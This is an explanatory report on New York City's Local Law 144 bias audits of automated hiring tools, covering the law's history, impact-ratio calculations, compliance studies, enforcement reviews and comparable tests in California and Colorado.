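# Deployer-Commissioned Audits of Vendor AI: What New York's Hiring Law Shows About Checking Models from Downstream

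## What does the New York law require, and of whom?

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has checked its results for differences by sex and race within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the findings. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

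New York's law makes the employer alone responsible for having a hiring tool audited, although most employers that use these tools lease them from vendors or recruitment platforms, which train and maintain the models. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) collects the statute, the 2023 rules and answers to common questions, and its official guidance states that the vendor "is not responsible for a bias audit of the tool". The employer therefore has to answer for a product that another firm made, and how well it can do so depends on what the vendor is willing to provide.

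### The chain from builder to candidate

A hiring tool involves a builder, a vendor, a deployer and a candidate. The builder trains the underlying model. The vendor sells or licenses the finished tool, and may have built the model itself or used another firm's. The deployer is the organisation that uses the tool in its own decisions, here an employer or an employment agency. The candidate is the person whose application the tool scores or sorts.

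When a retailer licenses a résumé screener, the vendor holds the model, its training data, and sometimes the hiring outcomes of many customers. The retailer knows whom it interviewed and what the job required, but may not know why the screener ranked one applicant above another. On the day of the vote, New York City Council (2021) gave as a reason for the law that employers are often unaware of a tool's internal mechanics and its potential to reproduce bias. Candidates know even less and have no purchasing power. AI Now, a research institute, told the Council in November 2020 that vendors court employers, not workers, as customers, and that several prominent vendors offered to cover those customers' legal liabilities.

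Assurance is evidence from an examination, meant to let others rely on a claim about a system. Its value depends a good deal on who examines the system. In first-party assurance, a firm checks its own work. In second-party assurance, the assessor works for someone with a stake in the deal, such as a customer checking a supplier. In third-party assurance, the assessor is an outsider with no stake in the result. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which independent audits tended to be of higher quality than audits by internal teams or contracted second parties.

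New York's law calls for third-party assurance, so the auditor may not be employed by, or have a financial interest in, the employer or the vendor. But the employer, who is the vendor's customer, must make sure the audit happens, and the auditor may see only what the employer can get from the vendor. Groves and colleagues point out that in finance and environmental regulation, third-party auditing relies not only on independence but also on published audits, professional standards, and a body that deals with malpractice. New York has published audits, but the city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

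### How the duty moved from sellers to employers

The bill began as a rule about sales. A Council member introduced it on 27 February 2020 under the title "Sale of automated employment decision tools", according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Council Bill Would Regulate Use of Algorithms in Hiring* (2020). The Consumer Data Industry Association (2020), which represents credit bureaus and background-check companies, wrote in a letter opposing the first draft that it would ban the sale of a hiring tool unless the tool had gone through a bias audit in the previous year and came with a yearly audit service at no extra cost. Employers would only have to tell candidates, within 30 days, that they had used a tool and what it had screened for.

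Civil-liberties groups also disliked the draft, but for different reasons. In *Testimony of Daniel Schwarz* (2020), Schwarz said on behalf of the New York Civil Liberties Union that a rule about sales would not cover tools already in use or tools that employers had built in-house, as Amazon had done. Schwarz also expected vendors to audit themselves or hire friendly auditors. In the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.) letter *RE: Int. 1894-2020* (2020), twelve organisations argued that no test before a sale can establish disparate impact, a marked difference in outcomes between groups whether or not anyone intended it. City law measures disparate impact against the pool of people who applied or could have applied for a particular job, and those records belong to employers. The twelve wanted audits that involved vendors and employers together.

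The bill the Council passed on 10 November 2021 placed a duty on employers only. It banned the use of unaudited tools, replacing an earlier ban on selling them. The introduction to the Council's announcement that day still describes a ban on sale, while the entry for the bill describes an audit before use. Brookings' *Why New York City is cracking down on AI in hiring* reports the vote as 38 to 4, though that commentary says vendors conduct the audits. The mayor neither signed nor vetoed the bill, and it became law in December.

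Wright et al. and Groves et al. give the same two reasons why the law binds only employers. First, a city can regulate employers within its borders, but most developers and hiring platforms are legally based elsewhere. Second, employment law concerns an employer's decision about a person, and a software platform is not usually directly responsible for that decision.

The jurisdictional reason is the stronger one, but it cannot have seemed decisive at first, because the 2020 draft would have regulated sellers. The twelve organisations' argument about applicant pools is another reason to cover employers, but it does not justify exempting vendors, and the organisations had not asked for that.

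### What an employer has to do

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency in charge, needed two rounds of proposals and public comment to write the rules. It finished in April 2023, so it did not begin enforcing the law until July, although the law's start date was 1 January.

The law applies to automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), which are software whose scores, classifications or recommendations substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring or promotion. Whether a tool qualifies depends partly on how much weight the employer gives its output. The job must be at a New York City office at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. Using an employment agency located in the city also counts. The law covers early screening as well as the final choice, but not searching a résumé bank or inviting people to apply, because nobody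 has yet applied for a specific position.

Before using a hiring tool, an employer covered by the law must make sure the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, and must then have the audit renewed each year it keeps the tool. The auditor calculates outcomes by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by each combination of the two, using the categories that large employers already report to the federal government, which do not include age or disability.

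The audit must use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool, which may be pooled from several employers. An employer that has already used the tool may rely on pooled data only if it contributed its own records, but a first-time user may rely entirely on other employers' records. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, meaning any data that isn't historical, but the summary must then explain where it came from. DCWP has set no standard for test data and no threshold for statistical significance, so the auditor decides both.

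Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit results in the employment section of its website, or a clearly labelled link to one. The summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, each group's number of applicants, rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. An auditor may leave a group out of the ratio calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give that group's numbers and the reason for the omission. The employer must also state when it began using the tool and keep the page up for six months after the last use.

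Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must name the qualifications or characteristics that the tool will assess. Employers can send it by letter or e-mail, or post a standing notice on their careers page that doesn't mention any particular job. The notice must also explain how to request an alternative process, but this law does not require the employer to provide one. Groves and colleagues therefore overstate candidates' rights when they describe a right to opt out in favour of a human decision.

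The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and for any other violation on the same day, and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation, and so is each failure to give a required notice. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, which is $1,500 a day for 365 days. They add that the law does not make clear whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting. *Don't Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, includes these tools among the systems that companies should inventory now.

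### The arithmetic of a bias audit

The audit's main calculation is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 40 of the women advance. The selection rates are 50% and 40%. Men have the higher rate, so their impact ratio is 1.0, and the women's is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8.

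That figure is exactly at the threshold of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from federal guidelines on employee selection under which an impact ratio below 0.8 is evidence of disparate impact. Had 39 women advanced instead of 40, the ratio would have been 0.78, below the threshold. A ratio below 0.8 does not prove unlawful discrimination, since the employer may be able to show that the selection criteria are relevant to the job, and a higher ratio does not rule it out.

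The rule also doesn't account for sample size. Even if the tool favoured neither sex, a gap of ten percentage points or more would occur by chance about 15 times in 100 with 100 people in each group, but almost never with 1,000, yet the ratio is 0.8 in both cases. This is one reason why, as the twelve organisations noted in their letter, federal agencies also run significance tests and courts have refused to adopt any single arithmetic measure.

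Many tools produce a score and leave the cut-off to the employer, so there is no selection to count. For these tools, the rules use a scoring rate, which is the share of a group's applicants who score above the median of the whole sample. The city gives the example of a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Of the 92 men, 54.3% score above the median, compared with 44.7% of the 76 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.82, just above four-fifths. The disparity is much larger when the same data are broken down by sex and race together. Hispanic men have the highest scoring rate, at 75%, and Asian women the lowest, at 25%, for a ratio of 0.33. However, the example includes only 12 Asian women, so their rate is based on three people scoring above the median. The scoring rate also doesn't show who reaches the top tenth of scorers, even if those are the only applicants an employer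 interviews.

Neither rate measures how accurately the tool judges candidates. Raghavan (2020), in *Testimony of Manish Raghavan before New York City Council Committee on Technology*, asked the Council to require a measure of differential validity, which means that a tool judges members of one group more accurately than those of another. A tool that is good at spotting the best white candidates but poor at spotting the best Black ones could advance both groups at the same rate, for a perfect ratio of 1.0, while screening out more of the strongest Black applicants. The final rules do not require this measure. Raghavan advised reading any audit as a test for specific behaviours, since it "cannot certify that a tool is free of bias".

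Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports a federal memo from June 2026 arguing that enforcement against disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination. New York City's own rules set the formulas, so employers there still have to calculate and publish the ratios regardless of the federal position.

### What the law leaves out

Local Law 144 uses the arithmetic of the four-fifths rule but not its threshold, so it sets no maximum disparity. An employer whose audit found an impact ratio of 0.33, as in the city's example, could post the table, send the notices and keep using the tool without breaking this law. DCWP's guidance confirms that the law requires no further action after a bad result. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply and may require the employer to act.

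The twelve organisations had seen this gap in the 2020 draft. They asked for liability for selling or using a tool that an audit had found to be biased, for audit results to go to the city's Commission on Human Rights, and for a public list of banned tools. None of this is in the final law. There is no central register of audits, so anyone who wants to compare them has to visit employers' websites one at a time. DCWP's complaints page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, has the same limits as the statute. People can report a missing audit, summary or notice, but DCWP passes complaints that a tool discriminates to the Commission on Human Rights.

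Local Law 144 places no duty on vendors, which matters most when an employer tries to comply. In one of the city's examples, the employer asks its vendor for a bias audit, and the vendor gives an independent auditor the records it has collected from several customers. The guidance allows this, and it may be a small employer's only practical option, but the vendor can refuse without violating the law. The employer would then violate it by continuing to use the unaudited tool, so its remaining options are to bargain with the vendor, commission an audit from its own records, or stop using the tool.

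### The bet on publicity

The law sets no pass mark and imposes no duty to fix a tool, so its effect depends on what people do with the published numbers. The rough idea was that a candidate who learns that an employer uses a tool with poor ratios might apply elsewhere. The employer, worried about its applicants and reputation, would press the vendor or switch suppliers, and the vendor would improve the tool to keep its customers. The yearly audit requirement would also create a market for auditors, who would spread better practice. Groves and colleagues describe this as relying on transparency, job seekers' autonomy and reputational pressure instead of limits on companies or proactive investigation by regulators.

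Some of the bill's supporters put more weight on the employer as a buyer. In *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before New York City Council Committee on Technology*, Stoyanovich (2020) said that audits would help employers evaluate vendors' claims during procurement. For that purpose, Stoyanovich wanted uniform public criteria and evidence of whether a tool works, including whether it beats a coin flip at finding good candidates. The 2023 rules supply common formulas for the ratios but require no evidence of effectiveness, which a buyer would presumably want first.

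The candidate's part in the plan looks weaker. Wright and colleagues point out that no law makes employers disclose the bias of their human reviewers, so someone who sees a ratio of 0.75 cannot tell whether a human reviewer would have treated them better. A summary also does not have to explain that a lower ratio is worse. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work by making employers pause, measure outcomes and ask whether they need the tool, and they mention employers who claim to have given up such tools in New York.

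Several employers that use the same tool can rely on one audit of pooled data and post the same table, even if their own results differ widely. Such tables can help an employer choose between two vendors, but a candidate comparing two employers that use the same tool may find identical numbers on both websites.

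## How many employers complied, and did anyone check?

Few New York employers have posted an audit that a job seeker could find. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers. *Null Compliance*, by Wright and colleagues, reports that the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. DCWP, the agency that enforces the law, later checked some published audits, taking the companies' names from this research and from a similar list by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

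### Searching as a job seeker would

Wright and colleagues began with 568 employers that had hired Cornell graduates from the classes of 2021 and 2022. Each had hired a communication or information science major, or at least two students from any field. The researchers added the country's top 100 internship providers and employers they identified in a pilot search that summer. They then dropped businesses that had no presence in the United States or were located in states far from New York, and drew 391 at random from the remaining 511.

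The students came from a large lecture course and took part for extra credit. After an hour of training, they searched each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for up to 30 minutes, about as long as a dedicated job seeker might spend. Two students searched for each company in the first round, and there was less overlap in the second. They recorded anything that might plausibly count, and the researchers then checked it. Of the records that students thought might be audit reports, 31% were audit reports. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, also e-mailed the employers twice to ask about missed documents and received two more audit reports in reply.

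| Employers | Number | With an audit report | With a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The first row is the most useful, because notices typically appear alongside an active job listing. Several employers had posted the same report as their vendor, so there were only 13 different reports among the 18.

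Every employer the law covers needs both documents, but only 11 had published both in a form that met the researchers' understanding of the rules. Another seven had published an audit but no matching notice, which may be lawful because an employer can send the notice by e-mail or letter. Two others had published a notice telling candidates that they use a tool, but no matching audit. These two cases are the closest to visible violations in the data, though the students may have missed the audits.

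The students could easily have missed notices and audits that employers had posted. They often ran out of time after clicking through an average of 17 pages for a notice and 19 for an audit. Some employers put the documents in the website's footer, others in a careers FAQ or behind a drop-down menu. Large employers also publish privacy notices, diversity reports and pay audits, which even trained students struggled to tell apart from a bias audit. Some statements that students took for notices were announcements that the company did not use automated hiring tools.

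The study has other limits. Employers that recruit at Cornell tend to offer professional jobs that require credentials, and employers that hire cashiers or warehouse staff may use different tools and disclose them differently. The students did not apply for the jobs, to avoid harming their own prospects, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

The count is probably inflated because the researchers added employers to the list after finding their audits in the pilot search. That search had found audits from 14 employers, as well as five from vendors that the law does not cover. If all 14 employers were among the 511, a random draw of 391 would include about 11 of them on average. More than half of the 18 reports could then come from employers already known to have posted one, and the share among the rest would be nearer 2% than 5%.

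### What a missing audit can mean

The law covers an employer only if it uses a qualifying tool and gives the output enough weight, so 14 out of 267 can't be read as a compliance rate of 5%. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets those conditions. No public body confirms the decision, and the law offers no formal way to challenge it.

Wright and colleagues call the result null compliance, meaning that outsiders cannot treat a missing audit as a violation because they cannot tell whether the law applied. The term describes only what the public knows; each employer is still either complying or not. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing document, and these reasons have different legal consequences under the city's rules.

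| Why an outsider sees no audit or notice | What it means under the law |
|---|---|
| The employer does not use an AEDT | No violation |
| It uses one and does not know about the law | A violation, if the job is covered |
| It uses one and has decided that the law does not apply | Depends on whether the employer is right |
| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking or waiting for an auditor | A violation, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
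| It has had an audit done and keeps the results private to limit its legal risk | A violation, if it uses the tool |
| It has had an audit done and sends its notices by e-mail or post | Lawful as to the notice, but the audit summary must still be online |
| It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Depends on where they are and how clearly it labels them |

A student with a web browser sees the same thing in all seven cases. Asking employers does not resolve this either, because most of those that answered the researchers' e-mails said the law did not apply to them, and nobody outside the company could check.

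The compliance rate is the share of covered employers that complied. Assuming that all 14 employers with New York jobs and a posted audit were covered, and that their audits met the rules, the rate would be 100% if they were the only covered employers among the 267, 50% if 28 were covered, and about 5% if all 267 were. The search did not establish how many of the 267 used a covered tool, so it cannot narrow this range.

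Even the 14 may include some employers that the law does not cover, which would make compliance look more common than it is. One company in the study posted a bias audit under a long disclaimer saying that it did not consider its tool an AEDT. Cautious firms may publish an audit just in case, and auditors have a commercial reason to encourage them.

Wright and colleagues recommend that employers publish their audits in a common repository. Researchers could then count the audits reliably without searching website footers and menus. They still would not know how many employers should have published one, because the law does not require employers that post nothing to declare that they use no such tool or explain why theirs falls outside the law.

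A later collection analysed by Gerchick and colleagues contained 44 reports by November 2024. That is more than twice the students' total, but it doesn't show that compliance rose, because this count also lacks a denominator.

Researchers found 2024 successors to only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023. A missing second audit is more suspicious than a missing first one, because publishing the first suggests that the employer thought the law applied to it, or at least might. But an employer that stopped using the tool did not need a new audit, and at least while the old audit stays online, outsiders cannot distinguish that employer from one that illegally kept using the tool without a new audit.

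### The state's review of the city

DCWP has had more opportunity than the students to find out which employers the law covers, but it has mostly waited for complaints. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published in June 2024. A year later, the agency's commissioner at the time told the City Council that DCWP had not received a significant number (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

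Mayuga said the law had been hard to implement because DCWP was not expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and the administration that left office soon after the law passed had given it no new resources. Bias audits were also new and undefined. DCWP had therefore turned to the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for advice on the rules and held roundtables with auditors, business groups and civil-rights advocates. Mayuga described the agency's approach to enforcement as "education-first".

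In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's work on the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* gives a fuller account and agrees with it on the main findings. Both sources have a commercial reason to expect stricter enforcement, because DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers on compliance, and Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that offers help with bias audits.

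The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials at DCWP, the technology office and the city's Commission on Human Rights, read DCWP's procedures, and tested how it took complaints. They also checked the published audits of 32 companies that DCWP had already reviewed. DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt say these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting.

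These were potential violations, and one company may account for several, so the figure does not mean that 17 of the 32 employers broke the law. But a few borderline judgements cannot explain the gap between one and 17. DLA Piper attributes the gap to DCWP's failure to use its formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews or to consult the technology office when deciding whether an employer had broken the rules. DCWP had sought that office's help in writing the rules.

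DCWP took the names of the 32 companies from the Cornell and ACLU lists, so all of them had published an audit, and their audits were the easiest to check. This kind of review can catch a bad audit, but it misses any employer that uses a covered tool and posts nothing.

For those employers, the city relied on complaints, and it received only two in the two-year period, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. Part of the trouble was the city's 311 telephone line, which takes complaints for all its agencies. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report that on one call, the city told the caller to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The city failed to record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools, and DCWP's website had no clear instructions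 for filing one.

Misrouting alone does not explain why DCWP received only two complaints, however. If only a quarter of complaints got through, the total would still be about eight, in a city with millions of workers. The agency receives far more complaints under other laws it enforces. DCWP's *Worker Protection Metrics* for 2025 list 829 complaints under the law on paying freelancers, 734 under the laws on delivery workers and 14 about commuter benefits.

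Complaints are a poor way to find violations of this law in particular. A freelancer knows when a client hasn't paid, but a candidate whom a tool ranked too low for an interview may never learn that the employer used one, and is even less likely to know whether the employer gave its score enough weight for the law to apply. A better telephone line for complaints would only partly help.

DCWP replied that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited, which fits what Mayuga had told the Council. It also said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That claim is weak, because the agency had reviewed only employers with published audits and had found one problem where the state's staff found 17.

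The city accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training and a full record of each case. It also said it would consult the technology office, review bias audits more thoroughly and monitor whether employers renew them every year. Investigators would interview employers, ask for demonstrations of their tools and read the documentation. They could then learn how an employer uses a score, which posted audits don't have to show.

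But DCWP declined to study why it received so few complaints, or to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It also declined to fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had found, though it said it might look at some of them. The promised improvements therefore apply mostly to employers that have published an audit or attracted a complaint.

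Sources disagree about whether the city could have gone further. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller's office found that the law allows proactive enforcement but DCWP rarely uses it. By their account, DCWP cited its resources in reply, not a lack of legal power, which favours the Comptroller's reading. If that reading is right, null compliance limits researchers and job seekers much more than it limits the city, because DCWP could ask employers that have posted nothing what software they use and how much weight they give it.

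### Enforcement under a new commissioner

DCWP changed direction in January 2026, when Sam Levine became commissioner under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Levine had run the consumer protection bureau at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose work included addressing discrimination by AI systems. *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), an April alert from the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes DCWP as having begun to act like a local FTC. Its early targets were hidden fees, hard-to-cancel subscriptions, and delivery companies that underpay their couriers. It also won a judgment, with more than $2.2 million in penalties, against an employment agency that charged job seekers illegal placement fees. The alert does not mention the hiring-tool law, even in its list of what companies should review.

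Levine did not mention it either when asking the City Council for money in March. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026) reports 1,230 investigations in the previous year and a $38.9 million settlement with Starbucks over work schedules, the largest worker-protection settlement in the city's history. DCWP can evidently take on a big employer when it decides to.

By May the agency's budget had improved. In a second *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), Levine said that it was now authorized to have 561 staff, the most ever, up from 484 in March. The number at work had fallen from 425 to 409. The mayor's plan adds 181 posts over three years, and Levine said that the first would go towards carrying out major new laws.

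AI has since become a higher priority for the agency. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, from October 2026, reports a speech in which Levine set out the administration's AI strategy, emphasizing enforcement of existing laws. In November, WilmerHale listed algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and described a new Research and Analytics Division that gives DCWP more capacity for complex, data-based investigations. The division could supply some of the expertise Mayuga said the agency lacked. WilmerHale also notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, though it describes the agency's powers mainly in connection with consumer protection law.

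Some City Council members want a separate body to share the work. A bill that Hoodline reported in May 2026 would create an AI office with its own online complaint portal. The office would inform the public and recommend enforcement actions or refer cases to other agencies. The office could make complaining easier, but candidates would still need a way to know whether they had grounds for a complaint.

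DLA Piper told employers in January 2026 that they might face more investigations and higher penalties. As of early December, there was no public report of a penalty under the hiring law. Levine's two testimonies list DCWP's cases and settlements in some detail, and none concerns a hiring tool. The agency's 2025 figures show $4.1 million in penalties under its worker-protection laws but have no line for the hiring law. There may still have been a penalty, because DCWP may record such cases elsewhere, and Timko and Schmidt describe enforcement actions up to mid-2025 as rare, which leaves room for some. If DCWP has fined anyone, it has not used the case to warn other employers.

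## How can an employer use a hiring tool and stay outside the law?

An employer in New York City can use a hiring tool without an audit if the tool does not "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. In 2024, *Null Compliance* and *Auditing Work* both reported no known tool on the market that fully replaced human judgment in hiring. Whether the law covers a tool has therefore depended mostly on the meaning of "substantially assist", a phrase from the 2021 statute that DCWP defined in the rules.

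### Three uses that bring a tool under the law

DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) lists three ways of using a score, ranking or other simplified output that count as substantially assisting or replacing judgment:

- The employer relies on the output alone and considers nothing else.
- The employer considers the output alongside other criteria and gives it more weight than any one of them.
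- The employer lets the output overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, which may be a person's decision.

All three describe how the employer uses the tool. A résumé screener that scores applicants from 0 to 100 runs the same code and makes the same mistakes whether the employer rejects everyone below 60 without reading their résumés, averages the score with a recruiter's rating, or ignores it. The vendor can't tell from the product alone whether the law will apply to a given customer.

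Relying on the output alone is the easiest of these uses to recognise, and it is probably most common early in the process. The law covers screening as well as the final choice, so an employer that interviews only applicants who score above 60 relies on the score alone at that stage, even if the interviews then decide who gets the job. Wright and colleagues found employers whose websites said they did not rely solely on such tools. That statement does not put them outside the law, because the other two uses also count.

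A score can overrule someone only if that person has already reached a conclusion. Suppose a recruiter decides to reject an applicant, who then scores above 80 and advances because company policy advances everyone with such a score. The score has overruled the recruiter. If the recruiter sees the score first and then decides to advance the applicant, there was no earlier conclusion to overrule, though the score may have had just as much influence. On this reading, an employer could avoid this part of the test by showing recruiters the score before they open the résumé.

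### Two employers with the same score

Under the weighting test, a difference of one percentage point can decide whether an employer needs an audit. Suppose two employers license the same screener and rank applicants by a weighted total of the tool's score, a recruiter's rating and a work sample, each marked out of 100. Employer A weights them 34%, 33% and 33%, so the tool's score carries the most weight and the law covers Employer A. Employer B weights them 33%, 34% and 33%, so the recruiter's rating carries the most weight and Employer B needs no audit.

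An applicant who gets 40 from the tool and 80 on each of the other two marks would score 66.4 overall at Employer A and 66.8 at Employer B. No applicant's totals could differ by more than one point, because the employers assign only 1% of the weight differently. Yet someone who applied to both would have the law's protection at only one of them.

Larger differences in weight can also point the wrong way. The table assumes that the tool's score never overrules another conclusion.

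| Weight of the tool's score | Weights of the other criteria | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 33% and 33% | Yes |
| 33% | 34% and 33% | No |
| One third | One third each | No, because a tie is not more weight |
| 49% | 51% | No |
| 20% | Eight criteria at 10% each | Yes |

A tool that supplies nearly half of the total can fall outside the law while one that supplies a fifth falls inside it.

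The stated weights may also be a poor measure of a tool's influence. If Employer B's recruiters rate almost everyone between 70 and 80, their rating can separate two applicants by at most 3.4 points in the total. Tool scores that range from 20 to 100 can separate them by up to 26.4 points. The tool would then affect the ranking far more than the recruiters would, despite its smaller weight. The rule does not specify whether "weighted" refers to the stated percentage or the effect on the result.

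Many recruiters don't assign percentage weights to the factors they consider. A recruiter who reads a résumé with a score beside it may not know how much the score mattered, so whether the law applies depends largely on how the employer describes its own process.

One way to stay outside the law does depend on the software. As Groves and colleagues describe the definition, the law covers a tool only if a computer sets at least some of its weights. It doesn't cover a formula whose weights a person chose by hand, even if they chose them in order to discriminate. Groves and colleagues say that this limits the law to deep learning, but that seems too strong, because a computer can also fit the weights of much simpler statistical models.

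### Who wanted a narrow definition

*Auditing Work* provides the main evidence on how the definition came about. Between July and December 2023, its researchers interviewed 16 people who worked with the law, including auditors, lawyers and consultants who prepare companies for audits. They had sent 42 invitations, and some auditors with published audits declined. They also analysed the 46 public comments that DCWP received in the last round of consultation, in January 2023. Of these, 13 came from civil-society organisations (some of the researchers were among the signatories), seven from developers, six from employment law firms, four from audit firms and three from job platforms. Labour groups were poorly represented, and only a few comments discussed in detail how the rules would affect job seekers.

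Vendors and platforms generally told DCWP that the law was too broad and onerous. Vendors asked for narrower definitions, more exceptions and more control over the audit, and one platform wanted to replace the independent auditor with an internal team. Civil-society groups often asked DCWP to drop the "substantially assist" criterion, because employers could use it to declare themselves out of scope. Industry commenters asked DCWP to keep the criterion, and it did.

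Interviewees who knew about the drafting said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Groves and colleagues conclude that this lobbying narrowed it until most companies considered their tools exempt. The comments clearly show that companies lobbied, but there is less evidence that they changed the definition. Interviewees described "substantially assist" as a last-minute addition, but the phrase was already in the statute, and New York City's *Proposed Rule Amendments* from December 2022 already contained the three-part test. The January comments may have helped to preserve this wording, but they can't have produced it. DCWP could have defined the phrase more broadly, but it could not have deleted it, because the Council had enacted it.

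No one has counted the companies that consider their tools exempt. Auditors hear from companies that are considering an audit, and those companies may not be typical. Auditors would also gain customers if the law were broader.

The industry has a more substantial argument than "too onerous". Crenshaw (2026) makes it for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, which responds to a broader test in Colorado. A trained reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as a tool. If the law treats that agreement as a sign of reliance, Crenshaw argues, it penalises accurate tools and removes the incentive to have a person check them. A narrow test rewards employers that keep people in charge. Wright and colleagues accept that New York's exemption may encourage employers to rely less on their tools.

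This argument works only if someone can tell how much an employer relies on a tool, and in New York the employer judges that for itself. Wright and colleagues would instead apply the law according to a system's purpose. It would cover any system that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Employers A and B would both need audits, and an investigator could establish much of what matters from the vendor's contract and documentation. Some employers would pay for audits of scores that their recruiters ignore, but that cost seems acceptable because those employers could turn the scores off.

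### What employers said when asked

Wright and colleagues also surveyed the employers whose websites their students had searched. They sent 387 follow-up e-mails in December 2023 and allowed about three weeks for replies. Only 26 employers, or about 7%, completed the survey. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two sent a bias audit. The remaining employer said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but did not use them for New York City jobs, in order to comply.

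An employer could truthfully have given one of the 23 denials if it had no hiring tool or if it gave its tool too little weight for the law to apply, so the denials can't all be counted as evasions. Too few employers replied for the survey to show how common each position was among the rest.

An employer that keeps a hiring tool out of its New York jobs is plainly within the law, and it spares applicants there from an unaudited tool. But applicants for its jobs in other cities are still screened with the tool, and nobody has to publish anything about how it affects them. The company in the students' search that posted an audit while denying that the law applied did the opposite.

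Some of the auditors that Groves and colleagues interviewed saw companies weighing this choice. One described a "first hurdle" with clients, who wanted to know whether the audit was a good use of resources. Others complained that the law's scope was too open to interpretation, and the auditors sometimes had to negotiate with a company's lawyers over whether it covered a system.

### The tests in California and Colorado

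California and Colorado have newer tests of how much a tool contributes to a decision, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. If a tool meets either test, applicants get notices and rights, but neither test triggers a yearly published bias audit like New York's.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the test in California's privacy regulations covers technology that substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The regulations also do not apply to a business that falls below all three size thresholds: about $28 million in annual revenue, personal information on 100,000 consumers or households, or more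 than half of revenue from selling or sharing such information.

California's test is narrower than New York's. An employer could give a score 90% of the weight and still fall outside California's rules if a qualified person properly reviewed each case. But a recruiter who approves whatever the tool recommends does not count as human involvement.

Colorado's test is broader. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaced a 2024 law that never took effect, covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about employment and other matters. The tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the act, unlike California's regulations, has no general exemption for decisions that a person reviews. An employer whose reviewers exercise independent judgment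 in every case might still argue that the tool had no material influence.

Colorado has had a dispute much like New York's over how small a factor must be to count as trivial. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions. Under the stricter one, an output could be more than trivial even if other factors mattered more, but it might be trivial under the looser one if other factors played "a significantly larger role". Crenshaw reports that the interim draft of 6 October adopted the looser definition. EPIC, a privacy group, told the October hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. The final rules are due by 1 January.

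Both states' tests would treat Employers A and B alike. In California, both would be outside the rules if a qualified person reviewed each applicant and could depart from the total. If they followed the total automatically, both would probably be covered. Colorado's stricter definition would have covered both. It is unclear whether its looser definition would have, because neither the recruiter's rating nor the work sample outweighs the score by much, but together they carry about two-thirds of the weight. The draft uses the plural "factors", which suggests adding them together, and that would help both employers.

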